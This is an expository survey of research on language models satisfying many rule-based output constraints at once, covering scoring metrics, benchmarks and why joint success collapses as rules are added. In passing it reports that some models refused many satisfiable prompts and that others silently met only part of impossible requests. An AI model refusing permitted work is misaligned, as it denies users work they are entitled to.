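# Getting language models to satisfy several rule-based output constraints at once

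## Rule-based constraints and how a set of them is scored

A request to a language model usually names a task and sets conditions on the answer, such as its length, its layout, or words to include or avoid. Researchers call these conditions constraints. A constraint is rule-based when a program can decide from the text of the answer whether the answer meets it. Models that usually obey one such rule often fail when a request carries five or ten, and for many uses an answer that breaks one rule is as useless as one that breaks them all. Researchers want to know how fast success falls as rules are added, why it falls, and which methods raise it.

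Take a bakery that wants a short notice about its new opening hours and sets five rules: at most 40 words, exactly three bullet points, the word "bread" somewhere, no commas, and "See you soon." at the very end. Suppose a model produces this:

> - From Monday the bakery opens at seven and closes at four.
> - Fresh bread, rolls and cakes will be on the shelves all day.
> - Sunday hours stay the same.
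>
> See you soon.

| Rule | What the program finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | 31 words | met |
| Exactly three bullet points | three lines that start with a hyphen | met |
| Contains "bread" | one match | met |
| No commas | one comma, after "bread" | broken |
| Ends with "See you soon." | the last characters match | met |

A verifier is the program or model that gives one of these marks. The answer gets four good marks out of five but still fails the request. Deleting the comma would satisfy the verifiers, but it would also change what the bakery sells to bread rolls.

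Real test items are similar. The *IFEval* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made model tests, includes one that requires a summary of the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with at least 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted sections.

### Which constraints a program can check

*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset and test built around requests with many constraints, defines the verifier as a function f(x, y, c) of the request x, the answer y and the constraint c. It returns 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if not. For a rule-based constraint, f is a short program, and for a model-based constraint, it is another language model that reads the answer and replies yes or no. The nine rule-based types are length, format, language, keyword, opening words, closing words, all capitals, all lowercase and no commas. The ten model-based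 types include tone, emotion, style and helpfulness.

Rule-based constraints fall into four rough kinds:

- Lexical rules fix which words or characters appear: include "bread", use no commas, avoid the letter k.
- Format rules fix the shape of the output, such as a bulleted list, all capitals, or valid JSON (a strict notation for data that other programs read).
- Length and counting rules set a number of words, sentences, paragraphs or repetitions.
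- Positional rules fix what stands at a given place, usually the beginning or the end.

Rule types can overlap. For example, "exactly three bullet points" is both a format rule and a counting rule. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, uses only two basic forms, count and position. It treats "include bread" as a count above zero and "no commas" as a count of zero. By contrast, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) sorts 36 rule types into eight groups, including a rule that a text must correctly state its own word count.

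The line between rule-based and model-based constraints is firmer, but some everyday wordings are hard to classify. A program can't check "about 200 words", for example, until somebody picks a tolerance. One of the RECAST templates states it in the request as "plus or minus 20%", so anything from 160 to 240 words passes. Other templates in the same group ask only for "around" a given number of words. The constraint is still rule-based, since the verifier must use some fixed band, but the request doesn't specify where the band ends. The term "word" also needs a definition. Vasileva defines it in the request as any run of characters between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. By that definition the bakery's notice has 34 words, because the three hyphens count too.

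"Mention bread once" is worse, since it could mean exactly once or at least once. A crude search for "bread" also matches "breadcrumbs". And if the bakery would accept "a warm loaf" as a mention of bread, the constraint concerns meaning, and only a person or another model can judge it. The wording becomes rule-based when it specifies the exact string, how many times it may occur, and whether capitalized forms and longer words containing it count.

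A model asked for JSON may put a stray sentence in front of it, such as "Sure, here it is:". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the IFEval test, scores such answers in two ways. Strict scoring applies the verifier to the answer as it stands, so the stray sentence breaks the rule. Loose scoring also tries the answer without its first line, without its last line, without the asterisks that produce bold type, and with every combination of these changes. That makes eight versions including the original, and the rule counts as met if any version passes. GPT-4 met every rule in 76.9% of requests under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. Zhou and colleagues point out that loose scoring can pass an answer that breaks a rule, since one that is too long may meet a word limit once its first line is removed. Strict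 scoring is the right choice when another program has to read the JSON, because the stray sentence will make parsing fail.

Vasileva rejected "maintain formal tone throughout", a demand for a novel argument in each paragraph, and factual accuracy as rule-based constraints because no fixed procedure can check them from the text. The remaining constraints can be checked, but each tests only a narrow property of the answer. When Vasileva audited the answers that passed a rule requiring a set number of code blocks, 82.4% contained empty blocks.

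### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the request and everything written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the end. This process never changes an earlier token. Models that write out their reasoning first can draft and count there, but they still write the final answer from left to right.

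For some rules this hardly matters. To follow "no commas", a model makes the same small decision at every step, and the only danger is a slip, which it can't undo. Among answers where a model tried to avoid a banned letter and failed, Vasileva found that 70.6% had their first violation in the first fifth of the text.

A word count is different because it is a property of the finished text. Halfway through a 40-word notice, the rule is neither met nor broken. The model has to finish its last sentence near the target, and it cannot trim the text if it overshoots. Near misses are common with such rules, and a yes-or-no verifier gives them no credit, so a 48-word answer fails a target of exactly 50. Vasileva's verifiers also compute partial credit. For a rule that no word may occur twice, answers earned 78.6% of the available credit on average, but only 28.4% passed.

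Endings have the same problem. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4, in July 2023, began sentences with a required word every time but ended them with one only 40% to 60% of the time. To end on a word such as "math", a model has to write a sentence that leads there naturally, whereas a first word has nothing before it to fit. The bakery's "See you soon." is easier because a model can put it on its own line. They also found exact counts harder than ranges, and both much harder than a simple minimum or maximum. These results are consistent with the left-to-right account but don't prove it, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

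Three families of methods try to get more rules obeyed at once.

Prompting changes only the model's input text, for instance by rewording or numbering the rules, or by requesting a plan or a second draft. It doesn't change the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers that obey the rules. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, verifiers score the model's own answers, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

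As a model generates an answer, activation steering changes its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token, without changing its weights. It usually does this by adding to the activations a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes the output towards a property such as brevity.

### Two rates for the same answers

To compare methods one needs a score for a whole set of constraints, and there are two natural choices. Suppose a test has m requests with k constraints each; k is the load. Let s<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the answer to request i meets constraint j, and 0 otherwise. The joint rate is the share of answers that meet everything:

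$$\text{joint rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a single broken rule turns the whole answer into a zero. The per-constraint rate is the share of single marks that came out as "met":

$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The bakery's notice contributes 0 to the joint rate and 80% to the per-constraint rate. Both formulas come from *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), where they are called the hard and soft satisfaction rates. Zhou and colleagues call them prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, and Vasileva calls them strict and marginal CSR. RECAST's main score for rules, RSR, is a joint rate over the rule-based constraints alone.

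The per-constraint rate says surprisingly little about the joint rate. Imagine 100 answers to requests with ten constraints, where the answers meet each constraint 90% of the time, so that each constraint fails in ten of them. If all the failures land on the same ten answers, the other 90 are perfect and the joint rate is 90%. It can go no higher, since an answer that meets everything must also meet the hardest constraint. Now spread the failures out. The first constraint fails in answers 1 to 10, the second in answers 11 to 20, and so on up to 100. Every answer now breaks exactly one rule, and the joint rate is zero. In general, if answers meet constraint j with frequency p<sub>j</sub>, then

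$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)\Bigr)\;\le\;\text{joint rate}\;\le\;\min_j p_j$$

The joint rate falls between these extremes if the constraints are independent, meaning that breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely. The frequencies then multiply, so ten constraints at 90% give a joint rate of about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). The range of possible joint rates is much narrower with fewer constraints. Two constraints at 90% allow a joint rate between 80% and 90%, and five allow anything from 50% to 90%, with 59% under independence.

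The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust model judges on long lists of rules. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o and human experts agreed 90.1% of the time when checking single constraints, but a verdict on ten constraints needs ten correct marks. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark answers that programs had already marked. With five rules per request, the programs found that 57.4% of answers met all of them, while GPT-4o put the figure at 81.5%. With more rules per request, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%, so a test that relied on GPT-4o would have missed most of the decline.

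Because the two rates can drift so far apart, they can also rank models differently. Here are two invented models, each with ten answers to requests that carry five rules:

| Model | Answers | Per-constraint rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | six meet all five rules, four meet only one | 34 of 50, or 68% | 60% |
| B | two meet all five rules, eight meet four | 42 of 50, or 84% | 20% |

Model B is the more careful writer by one measure and a third as useful by the other, if only perfect answers count.

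Something similar happens with real models. Vasileva scored fifteen of them on requests with one to twelve rules. Claude 4.6 Opus had a higher joint rate than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (31.6% against 24.1%) but a slightly lower per-constraint rate (55.6% against 56.6%). The cause is probably different from the one in the invented example. Claude 4.6 Opus satisfied a larger share of individual rules at every load from one to seven rules, and Flash-Lite satisfied a larger share at every load from eight to twelve. A twelve-rule request counts twelve times in the per-constraint rate but only once in the joint rate, and very few answers satisfy every rule at such loads anyway. Flash-Lite's advantage at high loads therefore raises its per-constraint rate but barely affects its joint rate. Rates pooled over different loads need to be broken down in this way, and comparisons at a single load are safer.

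A larger difference in ranking in the same results is mostly due to how the outputs were scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by joint rate and eleventh by per-constraint rate. The test required answers between special tags, which this model supplied only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the verifiers scored the whole output, including the reasoning, and many rules failed together.

For most practical purposes the joint rate matters more, since a form with one invalid field rejects the whole submission. The per-constraint rate is better for diagnosis because it still changes when the joint rate stays near zero, and splitting it by rule shows which rules the model breaks most often.

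### Early program-checked tests

The first widely used tests date from 2023. Their scores are out of date because newer models have long since overtaken the ones they measured, but their designs still influence the field. COLLIE appeared in July 2023 with 2,080 items built from 13 patterns of rules, most of which combine one to four basic rules. Yao and colleagues took the target values from real text (Wikipedia, news articles and old books), so every item had at least one natural answer. GPT-4 satisfied 50.9% of the items on average.

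Jiang and colleagues released FollowBench in October. It starts from a plain instruction and adds one constraint at a time, up to five, to show at which step a model fails. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 satisfied about three in a row. Programs check only part of the test, and GPT-4 judged the answers to the open-ended instructions, which make up nearly half of the 820.

IFEval, released in November, has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules drawn from 25 types. Zhou and colleagues attached rules to base tasks at random, used a language model to remove illogical combinations (such as five paragraphs in under 20 words) and vary the phrasing, then checked every prompt by hand. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual rules and satisfied every rule in 76.9% of prompts. With so few rules per prompt, the two rates could not differ much.

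| Test | Year | Constraints per request | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE | 2023 | mostly one to four | programs |
| FollowBench | 2023 | one to five | programs and GPT-4 |
| IFEval | 2023 | one to three | programs |
| ManyIFEval (Harada and colleagues) | 2025 | one to ten | programs |
| Constraint Saturation Evaluation (Vasileva) | 2026 | one to twelve | programs |

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a Chinese and English test for models that read images, points out that most such tests are still in English. Some of their rules don't carry over to other languages, such as rules about capital letters, which Chinese doesn't have.

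IFEval is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of adding rules, because its prompts with three rules set different tasks from its prompts with one, so a lower score at three might reflect harder tasks. FollowBench keeps the task fixed, but its set of mixed constraints has only 17 items for each number of constraints, and Harada and colleagues note that models sometimes scored better there with more constraints than with fewer. Their ManyIFEval takes 216 tasks from IFEval and gives each one rule, then two, and so on up to ten, using only rules that can all be satisfied together.

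## Independent failures and how they multiply

Language models could fail to satisfy long lists of rules even if the rules didn't interfere with each other. Suppose a model meets any one constraint with probability p and its failures are independent. An answer then meets all k constraints with probability p<sup>k</sup>, so each added constraint multiplies the joint rate by p. *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding models, explains its results this way. Even the best models scored below 90% on tasks with one instruction, and most of the leading models scored below 50% on tasks with three or more.

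The argument has three premises: models sometimes miss single constraints, their misses are independent, and p stays the same however many constraints the request carries. The first is plainly true, and the third is built into the formula. If all three hold, making models more reliable on single rules is enough to solve the problem. But if p falls as rules are added, a model that is nearly perfect on single rules can still fail on eight. Multiplication alone can't produce this drop in p.

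### Fifteen models, one to twelve constraints

Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, from August 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure the decline. A generator draws k rule types from a pool of 36 and fills in their values from fixed ranges, such as 40 to 60 for a target word count. It rejects combinations that no answer could satisfy, shuffles the rules and attaches them to a short writing topic. Fifteen models from eight families answered 4,527 prompts, and programs checked every rule. The curves below use only 4,083 of these prompts, because the other 444 are impossible on purpose, to show which rule a model breaks.

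Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate falls smoothly, from 70.7% with one constraint to 40.7% with eight and 29.2% with twelve. Vasileva fitted a simple formula to it:

$$\text{per-constraint rate}(k) \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. The fit used only data for one to eight constraints, yet it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average.

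The joint rate also starts at 70.7%, since the two rates are identical with one constraint, but it falls to 5.7% at eight constraints and 1.4% at twelve. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the fifteen models, drops below 50% joint success at seven constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus at six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at four. The other twelve drop below 50% at three or fewer.

Vasileva calls this a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change such as freezing, but the fitted joint curve has no abrupt point, and the 50% mark is only a convenient threshold. The curve is close to e<sup>−0.376k</sup>, so each added constraint leaves about 69% of the previous joint rate.

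Vasileva rated each rule type by how often models met it when it was the only rule, and found no significant difference in average difficulty between loads. Difficulty needed checking because the generator rejects about 32% of four-rule combinations and about 98% of twelve-rule ones, so the long lists that survive are an unusual selection and might contain harder rules. Sorting the prompts into easy, medium and hard thirds gave a similar answer. With one constraint, the easy third had a joint rate of 94% and the hard third 44%, but both were near 1.5% by nine to twelve constraints. A rule's position in the list hardly mattered, as the correlation between position and success averaged 0.029 in absolute value and changed sign from one load to the next.

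Length is harder to separate from load, since adding rules also makes the prompt longer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a survey of work on load, lists input length and answer length as separate causes of decline.

### Which rules suffer most

Vasileva found that some types of rule keep much more of their single-rule pass rate than others as the load grows. Structural rules, such as exact counts of words or paragraphs, lost about 7.3% of their starting rate with each added constraint, while lexical rules lost 3.6%, a ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3). Models always met an exact paragraph count when it was the only rule, but they met it only 40% of the time over all loads. For a ban on one particular word, the pass rate fell from 98% to 90%.

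The proposed explanation is that performance on a rule declines faster if the model has to keep track of the rule throughout the text than if one decision settles it. Vasileva roughly measures tracking as a rule's partial credit minus its pass rate, which is large when models often come close but still fail. This gap correlates with the slope of the decline at −0.584, meaning that rules with larger gaps tend to decline faster. But a rule's difficulty correlates with the slope almost as strongly, at 0.566, so the evidence for tracking in particular is weak.

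The banned letter, which has one of the widest gaps at 49 points, is also an awkward case. The paper lists it among the rules that degrade fastest and, a little later, among those that hardly degrade at all. The pass rates support the second description, since they are 47% for the rule alone and 45% at eight or more constraints.

The paper has other inconsistencies of this kind. It gives the number of constraint types as 36 in most places, but as 30 in the limitations section and one audit of the verifiers. The lower number is probably left over from an earlier edition with 30 types, which an appendix mentions. The introduction gives a joint rate below 2% at nine constraints, but in the results section the rate is below 4% at nine and below 2% only at eleven, which matches the fitted curve.

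These slips don't change the main results. The audit is more concerning because it disputed 10.2% of the failures in the older edition. In a typical case, a model kept the letter j out of its essay and then added a note saying it had avoided "j". The current edition scores only the text between answer tags, which removes about 80% of the disputed cases if the model supplies the tags.

### How closely failures are related

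To test independence, Vasileva computed the phi coefficient (φ) for 601 pairs of constraints. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no outcomes. It is 1 if a model always passes or fails two rules together and 0 if the outcomes are unrelated. If a model meets rules A and B with frequencies p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, it meets both with frequency

$$p_A\,p_B + \varphi\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

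The mean φ was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs lay within 0.05 of zero. If a model meets each of two rules half the time, a φ of 0.067 raises the chance of meeting both from 25% to 26.7%.

The strongest correlations are between rules that depend on the same feature of the output. A rule that the first letters of the sentences must spell a five-letter word also fixes the number of sentences at five, so a model that writes six breaks both this rule and the rule setting an exact sentence count (φ = 0.501). Rules about tables and bulleted lists correlate at 0.517, and two rules about the numbers in the text at 0.490. Pairs that share a feature had an average absolute φ of 0.113, against 0.058 for other pairs. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports much stronger correlations between rules about meaning. For DeepSeek-R1, having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language correlated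 at 0.866, as one might expect, since the two requirements are nearly the same.

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that the joint rate is therefore roughly the product of the single rates. This is a fair summary for pairs, but an answer with eight constraints contains 28 pairs, and their small correlations add up. The effect can be estimated with a model in which each answer has its own underlying success rate, and these rates vary just enough for any two constraints to correlate at 0.067. (If the rates follow a beta distribution, this is the beta-binomial model, which Harada and colleagues also tried on their data.) With an average rate of 40.7%, the chance of meeting all eight constraints is about 0.5%, six times the 0.08% expected under full independence.

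### Checking the product against the observed rate

The observed rate of satisfying all eight constraints is 5.7%, about 75 times the 0.08% that the average per-constraint rate predicts if failures are independent. The starting rate of 72% predicts 7.2%, which is much closer, but only because it ignores the drop in the per-constraint rate that the same experiment measured as constraints were added.

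The shape of the curve is wrong too. If the per-constraint rate falls as fitted and failures are independent, the joint rate should be

$$\left(0.72\times 0.922^{\,k-1}\right)^{k}$$

By this formula, each new constraint reduces the joint rate by a larger proportion than the last. The second would leave 61% of the joint rate and the eighth only 23%, whereas the fitted joint curve keeps about 69% at every step. A steady exponential decline is evidence against independent failures when the per-constraint rate is also falling, although it would be consistent with them if that rate were constant.

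Much of the gap comes from pooling models with very different pass rates. If one model obeys every rule and another obeys none, their average per-constraint rate is 50%. Raising that to the eighth power predicts that 0.4% of answers will satisfy all eight constraints, but half of them do. The fifteen real models differ nearly as much, with per-constraint rates at eight constraints ranging from 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.2% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that.

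| Assumption at eight constraints | Joint rate |
|---|---|
| Every model has the average rate of 40.7%, failures independent | 0.08% |
| Each model has its own rate, failures independent | 1.5% |
| Each model has its own rate, every pair correlated at 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because failures also cluster within each model's answers. Individual models satisfy all the constraints more often than the product of their per-constraint rates predicts. Claude 4.7 Opus's joint rate first fell below 50% at six constraints, so it was at least 50% at five. Its per-constraint rate at five was 80.2%, and the fifth power of that is only 33%. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5's joint rate was at least 50% at six constraints, where the product is 40%.

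An answer can fail as a whole, as many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's did when the answer tags were missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro left the tags out of 27% of its answers, and Kimi K2.6 left them out of a third. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals, and an explanation of why the rules can't be met will break most of those rules at once.

Cut-off answers have a similar effect, since a model that uses all its output tokens on reasoning never gets to the answer. Most models were limited to 4,096 output tokens. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under that limit and second after Vasileva raised it to 16,384. Prompts blocked by a provider's content filter don't count as failures in these results, so they can't have contributed.

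Many of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers met some rules and broke others, even though its joint and per-constraint rates are both 22.4%. Vasileva attributes the match to the missing tags. But the overall per-constraint rate gives long lists more weight than the joint rate does, and DeepSeek did worse on long lists, with its per-constraint rate falling from 80.8% with one rule to 11.6% with twelve. If each answer had met either every rule or none, the joint rate would therefore have been higher than the per-constraint rate.

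Whole-answer failures have little effect on the mean φ of 0.067. Vasileva computed φ separately for each model, using prompts with at least four constraints, and then took the median across models for each pair to keep differences between models from being mistaken for correlation. The median also limits the influence of the five models with many missing tags or refusals, because it depends mainly on the middle of the fifteen values. The mean φ therefore describes a typical model, while the 5.7% is an average over all of them, including those whose failures cluster most. The two figures are compatible, but the 5.7% can't be derived from the mean φ.

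Vasileva reports that, at every load up to eleven constraints, models satisfy all of them more often than independence predicts, but the comparison is flawed. It shows a 26-point advantage with a single constraint, where there is nothing to multiply and the prediction should be exact. This is probably because the prediction uses each rule's pass rate across all loads, which is far below its pass rate when it is the only rule. At twelve constraints the advantage falls to one point, which Vasileva treats as approximate independence. But the observed rate there is only 1.4%, so perfect answers were more than three times as common as predicted.

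Failures also cluster because some prompts are harder than others. A difficult topic or combination of rules makes every constraint in the prompt more likely to fail. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested this with fourteen models and 1,245 program-checked tasks, each with one to three constraints spread over a conversation. Every model met all the constraints in a task more often than the product of its per-constraint rates would imply, by an average of 3 percentage points at two constraints and 6 at three, where the average joint rate was only 12.5%. *ComplexIF* attributes this to shared task difficulty. Of the 1,168 tasks that nearly all models had answered, 36% were failed by all fourteen. The paper also counts empty and cut-off answers as failures, which adds some clustering, but only 1.4% of the answers were empty.

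*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found the same effect in an unrelated task, where three copies of a model judged the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to judge than others, and this alone predicted that all three copies would be wrong together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

An odd consequence of clustering in Xu and colleagues' results is that nearly all the models kept about a third of their single-constraint success rate at three constraints, whatever rate they started from. If p were constant and failures independent, a model that meets 16% of single constraints would keep about 3% of that rate, and a model that meets 41% would keep about 17%.

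### Arithmetic and real loss

Harada and colleagues separated the effect of multiplication from loss under load by predicting the joint rates of six models in two ways. They first multiplied the pass rates of rules given alone, then multiplied the pass rates of the same rules measured in a full list. With ten rules, the first method was off by 34 percentage points on average and the second by 2. Such a small error is less impressive when many joint rates are low, but with five rules the second method was still off by only 4 points. In their data, multiplication predicts the joint rate well enough if the individual pass rates already include the loss under load.

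Most of the loss can come from a single rule. In the companion test on Python code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models did no worse on each constraint as more were added. The average per-constraint rate was 33% with one constraint, 40% with two and 38% with three, while the joint rate fell from 33% to 12.5%. The joint rate therefore fell almost entirely because there were more constraints to fail. However, the results cover only one to three constraints, and they kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts. This filter removes the combinations that even strong models fail, so it may hide some decline in the per-constraint rate.

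We can make the same separation for Vasileva's models at eight constraints by raising their single-rule rates to the eighth power, then doing the same with their rates under load. The predictions in the last row are averages of predictions calculated separately for each of the fifteen models.

| Model | Rate with one rule | Joint rate if nothing were lost | Rate with eight rules | Joint rate with the loss |
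|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 88% | 80.2% | 17% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 15% | 66.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 2.3% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| All fifteen | 70.7% | 15% | 40.7% | 1.5% |

On average, multiplication alone would take the joint rate from 71% to about 15%. The loss under load would cut that by a factor of ten, to 1.5%, and clustering brings it back up to the observed 5.7%. These figures are rough because they treat all rules as equally hard and assume independence to isolate the other two effects. Still, multiplication and loss under load are both clearly large, so Vasileva's description of the collapse as pure multiplicative accumulation leaves too much out. The paper's practical advice, to raise per-constraint reliability, still makes sense if it means reliability in long lists and not just on single rules.

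Some of the measured loss comes from refusals, missing tags and tight output limits rather than from difficulty following rules. In a follow-up run with a larger output limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 87.7% of its per-constraint rate with each added rule, up from 73.0%. Much of the apparent loss for that model therefore came from reaching the output limit.

The decline also follows a different shape in each model, which the smooth average hides. Claude 4.7 Opus did slightly better with three rules (84.8%) than with one, and was still at 78.0% with six, but dropped to 44.0% with ten. Llama 3.1 405B declined mostly over the first few rules and had nearly levelled off by eight. At twelve rules, ten of the fifteen models scored above what their own fitted curves predicted. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), asked twenty models to include between 10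 and 500 keywords. The strongest models showed a similar pattern, with stable performance up to a threshold and a sharper decline after it. For such a model, assuming a constant percentage loss per rule would be a poor way to predict performance just beyond the number of rules tested.

The share of the collapse that comes from multiplying independent failures therefore depends on the model. Llama 3.1 405B misses more than a third of its constraints even when they are given one at a time, so multiplication alone would reduce its rate of perfect answers to 2.3% at eight constraints. GPT-5.5 misses fewer than one in sixty. If it followed each constraint as reliably in a group of seven as it does alone, it would still produce a perfect answer 89% of the time, but its actual rate fell below 50% at seven.

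## Constraints that make each other harder

A model may follow a rule less often when it is one of eight than when it is the only one. The cause could be the number of rules or the particular rules it is combined with. If only the number matters, a user can drop any rule to help the rest. If certain pairs of rules conflict, it makes more sense to identify those pairs and reword one rule in each.

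### Four ways for rules to affect each other

The bakery's notice can illustrate four relations between rules that are easy to confuse.

| Relation | Example | Sign in test results |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Any sixth rule makes the first five a little harder | Success falls by a similar amount whichever rule joins the list |
| Interference | Having to include "rolls", "cakes" and "pies" makes "no commas" harder | "No commas" fails more often beside the word list than beside other rules |
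| Shared feature | A sixth sentence breaks both "exactly five sentences" and "the first letters of the sentences spell BREAD" | The two rules fail in the same answers |
| Logical conflict | The notice must include "bread" and avoid the letter b | No answer ever passes |

Load and interference both lower a rule's pass rate, so telling them apart takes a comparison at equal load. Suppose a model meets "no commas" 98% of the time when it is the only rule, 90% of the time in five-rule requests without the word list, and 70% of the time in five-rule requests with it. Load costs 8 points here, and interference from the word list costs another 20. For rules A and B in requests with k rules,

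$$\text{interference of }A\text{ on }B = P_k(B\text{ met}\mid A\text{ absent}) - P_k(B\text{ met}\mid A\text{ present})$$

The difference is meaningful only if the tasks and the remaining rules are similar in both groups. Choosing the rules at random makes them similar on average.

Vasileva's failure correlations can't replace this comparison, because they use only requests that contain both rules. In the example, the model might avoid commas in 70% of the answers that include all the required words and also in 70% of the answers that miss one. The correlation φ would be zero, even though adding the word list lowered compliance with the comma rule by 20 points. The correlations therefore don't fully support Vasileva's conclusion that interference between pairs doesn't drive the collapse.

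A narrower kind of clash, in which meeting one rule tends to mean breaking the other, would make φ negative. Only one of the 601 pairs had a φ below −0.05, which counts against this kind of clash. That pair combined sorting items into a numbered list with writing sentences that are each longer than the previous two combined. Vasileva calls the pair synergistic, meaning easier together, but a negative φ means that both rules are met together less often than they would be if they were independent.

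The same data could be used to compare a rule's pass rate with and without another specific rule, which would be a more direct test. In eight-rule requests drawn from 36 types, a given pair appears together about 4.4% of the time, and each rule appears without the other about four times as often. Pooling results across fifteen models and several rule counts should give enough cases for the comparison.

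### When no answer exists

A request for three paragraphs of at least two sentences each needs six sentences or more, so it can't go with "exactly five sentences". With exactly six, only one arrangement works: two sentences in every paragraph. Seven sentences allow three arrangements, because the extra one can go in any paragraph, and ten allow 15. For n sentences, with n at least five, the number of arrangements is

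$$\frac{(n-4)(n-5)}{2}$$

Even compatible rules can leave a model almost no room. In the six-sentence case, a model that writes from left to right and puts a third sentence in the first paragraph has only three sentences left for the other two paragraphs, which need four. The text hasn't broken either rule yet, but no continuation can satisfy both.

A word limit makes it harder to meet minimums for sentence count and sentence length. Six sentences of at least ten words each can't fit into 50 words, and five fit only if each has exactly ten. Some conflicts are harder to spot, such as a ban on digits in an answer that must contain a numbered list.

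Vasileva's generator screens out such combinations, except in 444 prompts that are deliberately impossible. One type of impossible prompt bans the letter e but requires the word "telephone". All fifteen models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Grok families, answered the impossible prompts. No answer met every rule, and the models met 28.2% of the individual rules.

The paper lists 19 types of conflict with three topics each, which would make 57 of these prompts, but it reports 444. The number of checks implies an average of more than eight rules per prompt, so most of the 444 are probably long lists of rules with a contradiction somewhere.

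Vasileva finds that when two rules conflict directly, models consistently include required words over avoiding a banned letter, avoid digits over meeting a demand for numbers, and alternate short and long sentences over making them steadily longer or shorter. Two other tests set a ban on the letter r against sorting animals whose names all contain r, and a rule that every word be different against a rule that each sentence start with the last word of the one before. For these two, Vasileva suggests that models keep the rule they have done more planning for, but warns that each result rests on only three prompts.

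A simpler explanation fits all five cases, which is that when rules compete, models follow the one they satisfy more often when it is the only rule.

| Surviving rule | Met in the contest | Met alone | Losing rule | Met in the contest | Met alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required words | 73–100% | 98% | Banned letter | 0–7% | 47% |
| No digits | 84–91% | 99% | Numbers with a given sum | 0% | 49% |
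| Alternating sentence lengths | 56% | 87% | Steadily growing or shrinking sentences | 7% | 52% |
| Sorted list of animals | 33% | 65% | Banned r | 7% | 47% |
| Sentences linked by a shared word | 62% | 86% | Every word different | 2% | 47% |

At least one of the two rules has to fail, and the harder one usually does. These figures can be explained without assuming that a model weighs one rule against the other. They also show no general preference for bans or for requirements, since bans win over requirements about numbers but lose to requirements about words. The long lists follow the same pattern. Models obey a ban on a word 90% to 100% of the time and meet an exact character count at most 7% of the time, much as they do in ordinary prompts.

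In *VCIFBench*, a test that uses questions about short videos, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) asked whether models notice when a request is impossible. They wrote 100 requests containing two or three requirements that can't all be met, though removing any one makes the rest possible. One request requires the answer to mention the ingredients visible in a cooking video, but also requires every substantive noun phrase to refer to a person or a utensil.

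Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and seven smaller open models gave 1,000 answers in total, and only 60 of those answers pointed out a conflict. For 65 of the requests, no model pointed one out. The researchers looked more closely at 152 well-formed answers, and 60.5% of these satisfied a convenient part of the request and overlooked or broke the rest. In Vasileva's test, by contrast, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro often refused requests that they could have satisfied.

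### Limited capacity, or a harder task?

Vasileva presents the weak correlations as a challenge to earlier work, including a 2026 paper by Lv and colleagues. In Vasileva's account, that work assumes that particular constraints conflict, interfere or compete for shared resources. But constraints can compete for resources without any particular pair conflicting. If a model has limited capacity to track requirements, every new rule leaves less for the others. Vasileva also appeals to a finite resource to explain why compliance with some rules declines faster, so the disagreement is mainly about whether particular pairs of constraints interfere with each other.

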